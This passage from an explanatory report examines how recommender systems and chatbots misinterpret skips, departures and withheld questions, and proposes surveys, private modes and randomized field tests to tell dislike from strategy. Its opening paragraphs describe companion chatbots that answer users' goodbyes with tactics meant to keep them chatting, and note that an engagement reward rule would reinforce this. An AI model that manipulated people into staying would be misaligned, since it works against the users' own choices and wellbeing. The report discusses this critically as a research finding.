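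The Chai rule from 2023 would reinforce the hint. If a response must draw two more messages to count as good, an ordinary goodbye would almost always fail. In the experiment, an ordinary goodbye drew an average of 0.23 messages, so at most about one in nine people can have sent two or more. The hint drew an average of 3.6 and would often pass. A message such as "No, I really have to go" would count towards the total, so the rule would treat a user's second attempt to leave as evidence that she wanted to stay.

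De Freitas and colleagues do not show that any of the apps learned these replies from departures. They had no access to the companies' training data, and the replies could have other causes. Language models learn from fiction in which characters beg each other to stay, and on several of these apps users create the characters themselves. A company could also instruct its chatbot to prolong conversations. Flourish produced none of these replies, which fits the explanation that commercial incentives matter, but it is a single app that differs from the others in many ways.

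Of the six, only Chai is known from the published work described above to have trained a reward model on departures. It had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five that used these tactics. This doesn't show that training on departures is harmless, because the audit took place about two years after the Chai paper, and the company may have changed both its chatbot and its reward model by then. A direct test would compare replies to the same farewells before and after training on departures, with the chatbot's instructions and characters unchanged.

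## Trials of ways to tell dislike from strategy

A company that trains on skips and departures has to guess what they mean unless it gives people an easy way to explain them. Most video services have a button for this. TikTok's is called "Not Interested", and many users doubt that it works.

### Buttons for unwanted recommendations

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button with accounts run by software. They first had an account watch videos on one topic, such as cooking, until TikTok recommended many more of them. They then copied its viewing history to several new accounts, so that they could compare different behaviors from the same starting point. Two of these accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". The table shows what share of each pair's next 400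 videos was about cooking.

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. TikTok evidently gave the button more weight than the earlier viewing. Someone could therefore watch a cooking video she enjoys and then press the button to keep cooking out of her feed, without having to skip the video. The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten tests and about equally well in the other five.

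Press coverage was gloomier, with Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reporting that negative feedback has only a temporary effect unless the user keeps repeating it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the accounts that stopped giving negative feedback also started watching the topic again. Unwanted videos returned in 11 of 15 tests after skipping and in 5 of 15 after pressing the button. The researchers did not test accounts that stopped pressing the button but kept ignoring the topic.

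Whether a feed should resist such a change may depend on the user. A person who takes up cooking again probably wants the recipes back. Someone trying to give up gambling who watches one betting video in a weak moment doesn't want more of them, so a deliberate press should count for longer than the lapse.

The software accounts also had only one interest and pressed the button every time, which few people would do. Many people may not know about the button, since TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Not pressing it is therefore very weak evidence that someone wants more of a topic.

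Earlier evidence from real users was much less favourable. In 2022, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* examined YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. These figures come from a different service and are too old to show how well YouTube's buttons work now, but they are evidence that a company can offer a button for years without giving it much influence.

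### Why a weak button brings back avoidance

Consider again the listener for whom a song is worth 3 and a week of similar songs costs 5. She can skip the song, which is worth 0, or play it and press a button that prevents some share of the similar songs. If she believes that the share is *e*, playing and pressing is worth

3 − 5(1 − *e*)

This is positive only if *e* is above 40 percent. The table shows what she would do with YouTube's weakest and strongest buttons in Mozilla's test, and with TikTok's button. TikTok's button cut cooking videos from 30.5 to 4.75 percent of the feed, a reduction of 84 percent. The two studies measured effectiveness differently, so the comparison is only illustrative.

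| Share the button prevents | Value of playing and pressing | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | −1.45 | Skips |
| 43% | 0.15 | Plays the song and presses |
| 84% | 2.2 | Plays the song and presses |

With the weakest button, she goes back to skipping songs she likes, and the service gets neither an honest play nor an explanation. Her choice depends on whether she believes the button works, so a company gains nothing by improving it without convincing anyone. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed had tried various buttons and concluded that none changed anything. Some went further than skipping and watched videos while logged out or through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. YouTube could then learn little or nothing about their tastes from those videos.

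Even when a button works, the company can misread clicks on it if the label is vague. A user who clicks "Not Interested" could mean "I dislike this" or "I like this but don't want more". A recommender can satisfy her by treating both as a request for fewer such videos. The distinction matters when the company uses the same data to predict what she would enjoy in another setting, such as a playlist she plans to hear once.

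### Private and temporary modes

Another remedy is to promise users that some of their behaviour won't count. Haupt and colleagues' theoretical case for an automatic incognito mode depends on users believing that promise. It might mean that the company leaves a conversation out of the assistant's memory, excludes it from training, or deletes it from its servers. A company may do only one of these, so a chat that disappears from a user's history may still be on its servers.

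Nezhad and colleagues copied ChatGPT's interface as it was in autumn 2024, when memory and training had separate switches on separate settings pages. They report that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, and that earlier research found the opt-out hard to discover or use. When they displayed the training switch beside the chat, participants became more aware of it and used it more. So a user who leaves training switched on has not necessarily agreed to it.

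There is little direct evidence that private modes reveal interests people otherwise hide. Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users only about a hypothetical private mode, and Cox and colleagues' experiment did not establish that people tell a chatbot more when it promises to forget.

A private mode also reduces the data a developer collects, and most of the loss comes from people with something to hide. That loss should be measured against what those people would have typed without a private mode. Suppose users have 100 questions about debt. Without a private mode, they send 50 and keep the rest to themselves. With one, they ask 40 in ordinary chats and 60 in private, so the developer loses 10 questions it would otherwise have collected.

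| | No private mode | Private mode |
|---|---|---|
| Debt questions answered | 50 | 100 |
| Debt questions available for training | 50 | 40 |
| Debt as a share of the training data | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Users get 50 more answers, and the developer loses only ten training examples. The log was already misleading, because debt made up 10 percent of what people wanted to ask. The loss would be much larger if nearly everyone had been asking openly and then switched to private chats out of habit. A developer can limit the damage by counting how often each topic comes up in private chats without keeping the text, provided it tells users.

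### Asking people what they want

The most direct way to tell dislike from strategy is to ask users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

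Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Ranking by behaviour therefore did about as well as ranking by date for most content, but it misjudged political content, which provokes strong reactions. The tweets the algorithm chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side.

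The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Following people's stated wishes could therefore make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. The simulation can't show what a full feed would look like, because it had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

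The study compares behaviour with stated wishes across a whole feed and doesn't explain why people passed over particular items. To find out, a company has to ask them about those items. Three recent trials in video feeds come close to doing this.

At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, trained a recommender partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" The questionnaire appeared on about 0.5 percent of views and under 2 percent of people responded, which is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep the answers from disappearing among the clicks, the developers gave them a separate part of the model. For each pair of videos, one satisfying and one not, the penalty is

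−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the model's scores for the satisfying and the unsatisfying video. The penalty is 0.31 if the satisfying video scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. A further term in the training then moves the main recommender towards the same ordering.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system that surveys viewers on how well a video matches their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3 percent of the matches that the company's earlier rules for inferring interest had predicted, and those rules found less than half of the videos that did match. A model trained on the survey answers raised the first figure to 63.2 percent and found 66.1 percent of the matching videos.

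The third trial, *Retentive Relevance* by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also came from Meta. It asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The model promotes a video if it predicts at least a 76 percent chance of a positive answer, demotes the video if the predicted chance is below 38 percent, and otherwise leaves it alone. The table compares the three trials.

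| | Kuaishou | Facebook Reels | Bakhshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | Satisfaction with the video | Match with interests | Likelihood of returning for more |
| When it appeared | After seven seconds or half the video | After a video, in randomly chosen sessions | At random, including after skips |
| Length or size of the trial | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | Over 10 million users | 14 days |
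| Change in negative reactions | "Dissatisfied" answers down 0.7% and 1.1% in two settings | Low survey ratings down 6.8% | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6 percentage points |

All three trials assigned users at random, so the improvements probably came from the new training. The improvements are modest, and the first two were measured with the same survey that the model had learned to predict. The third is more persuasive because it was measured with "Not interested" feedback, which is separate from that survey.

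The timing of the question matters more for interpreting avoidance than the size of the gain. Kuaishou never asked about videos people skipped after two seconds, so its answers can't correct a misreading of quick skips. Bakhshi and colleagues deliberately included skipped videos. A company could use data like theirs to calculate what share of skipped videos people would have welcomed more of.

None of the three questions separates enjoying a video from wanting similar ones. A company could ask both about the same skipped video:

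| Would have enjoyed it | Wants more like it | Likely reason for the skip |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Dislike |
| Yes | No | Protecting the feed, or resisting a temptation |
| Yes | Yes | An interruption or a bad moment |
| No | Yes | A poor example of a topic the person likes |

### Whether the answers can be trusted

People can answer surveys strategically too. Meta uses its survey to promote and demote videos, so a viewer who understands this might say that a cat video doesn't match her interests at all, even though she loves cats, to avoid getting fifty more. She gains little by lying if the company asks what she wants in her feed and then follows her answer, but she has a reason to hide her tastes if it asks what she enjoys and uses the answer to fill her feed. A company that asks what she enjoys should therefore keep her answers out of her recommendations and tell her so.

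A problem that is harder to fix is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the Kuaishou trial, more than 98 percent of people ignored the questionnaire. Asking more often may not help, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make people less satisfied. Both Meta projects gave extra weight to the answers of people who seldom respond. Bakhshi and colleagues based the weights on characteristics such as age, region and platform use, and the weighted sample closely matched the wider population on all of them.

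Such weighting can't correct for a difference that the company doesn't measure. Suppose two men of the same age and country use the app equally often, but one talks freely about his health and the other closes every questionnaire. The weighting would count the first man's answers for both. Secrecy can make people both avoid content and refuse to explain why, so surveys probably understate how often people hide an interest.

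### A field test for strategic avoidance

An experiment can detect strategy without anyone having to admit to it. The music-player experiment lasted only minutes and had no record of which songs people privately liked. A music service could fill both gaps with its own users:

1. It recruits volunteers and asks each to rate 40 songs in private, including some they would probably skip. It promises to keep these ratings out of its recommendations permanently.
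2. It fixes the output. For four weeks, everyone's songs come from lists that the service prepared in advance, which include the rated songs. Nothing a listener does changes her list.
3. It divides the volunteers at random and gives them notices of equal length. One group reads that its plays and skips during these weeks will shape its recommendations afterwards. The other reads that they never will. Both statements are true, and both notices explain that the lists are fixed for now.
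4. After a few days, it asks a random sample from each group what they think the service is learning from, to check that they read the notice and believed it.
5. It compares how often the two groups skip songs that they had privately said they enjoy.

The table shows a result that would be evidence of strategic avoidance, with invented skip rates.

| Songs | Told that skips will count | Told that skips will never count |
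|---|---|---|
| Rated as enjoyable | 30% | 20% |
| Rated as unpleasant | 80% | 80% |

If half the songs are liked and half are disliked, the first group skips 55 songs in every 100. Of these, 40 are songs people dislike and ten are songs they like but would have skipped anyway, perhaps because of their mood or a phone call. The other five are liked songs that people skipped because the service was learning. A pipeline that labels every skip "not interested" would be wrong about 15 of the 55, and a third of those mistakes would be due to strategy. The five is a net figure, because some listeners may play a liked song to the end because it counts.

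If skips rose only for *unpleasant* songs, that would suggest people were teaching the service their real dislikes. No difference between the groups would be harder to interpret, because listeners might not be strategic, might not have believed the notice, or might skip out of habit even when it no longer matters. The belief check would help assess the second explanation, and a longer test would help assess the third. Skips made for self-control would be equally common in both groups, so they would not show up as strategy.

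Smaller effects take more people to detect. With one observation per person, about 290 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent. Detecting a difference between 20 and 22 percent would take about 6,500 in each group, which large services could easily recruit.

### The same test in a chat

An assistant's developer could give two groups of users the same model and, again truthfully, tell one that its chats over the next month will help train future models and the other that its chats won't. If 1,000 people in the first group asked 60 questions about debt and 1,000 in the second asked 90, the prospect of training would have deterred about 30 questions in the first group. The developer would know how many questions were missing, but not who had withheld them. The trial also wouldn't detect questions that people would withhold under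 either notice.

Both groups in the privacy test have to use the same model because people adapt their requests to the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests, but the second more often writes an excellent one, which encourages people to bring it harder tasks. The second model is also better at those, but its overall success rate is 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for the first, because it gets more of them. If the two groups used different models, the developer couldn't tell whether a change in their questions came from the notice or from the answers.

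Even with one model, the conversations diverge, because a person who leaves out her income gets a vaguer answer, which influences what she types next. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the first messages people send after reading the notice, before any answer can affect them. But Li points out that users who have learned not to ask something may take time to discover that they now can. Someone who has hidden her debts from chatbots for two years may need weeks to change. The developer should report early and late results separately, since the early ones better isolate the notice's effect and the late ones are closer to settled behaviour.

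### Ethical limits

The notices must be true and stay true. Users might reveal a pregnancy or a crime because the company had promised not to train on their chats. If the company later trained on those chats, or let a contractor read them, the harm could be serious and impossible to undo. A company that can't guarantee it will permanently exclude the chats shouldn't run the test.

The other group faces a different risk, because a reminder that chats become training data might stop someone from asking about chest pain or an abusive partner. The developer should recruit only adults who agree to take part in a study of how people use the assistant, leave the ordinary privacy settings available to everyone, and stop early if the group that received the reminder asks fewer urgent health questions. The developer should still count people who switch training off as part of that group, because removing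 the most cautious people would hide the effect.

Finally, the company should use the results only to correct estimates for groups. It could learn from the music test that a third of its mistaken labels come from strategy, and then give skips less weight as evidence of dislike. It shouldn't try to identify which listeners secretly like film scores and then recommend more of them, because those listeners skipped the scores to prevent such recommendations.
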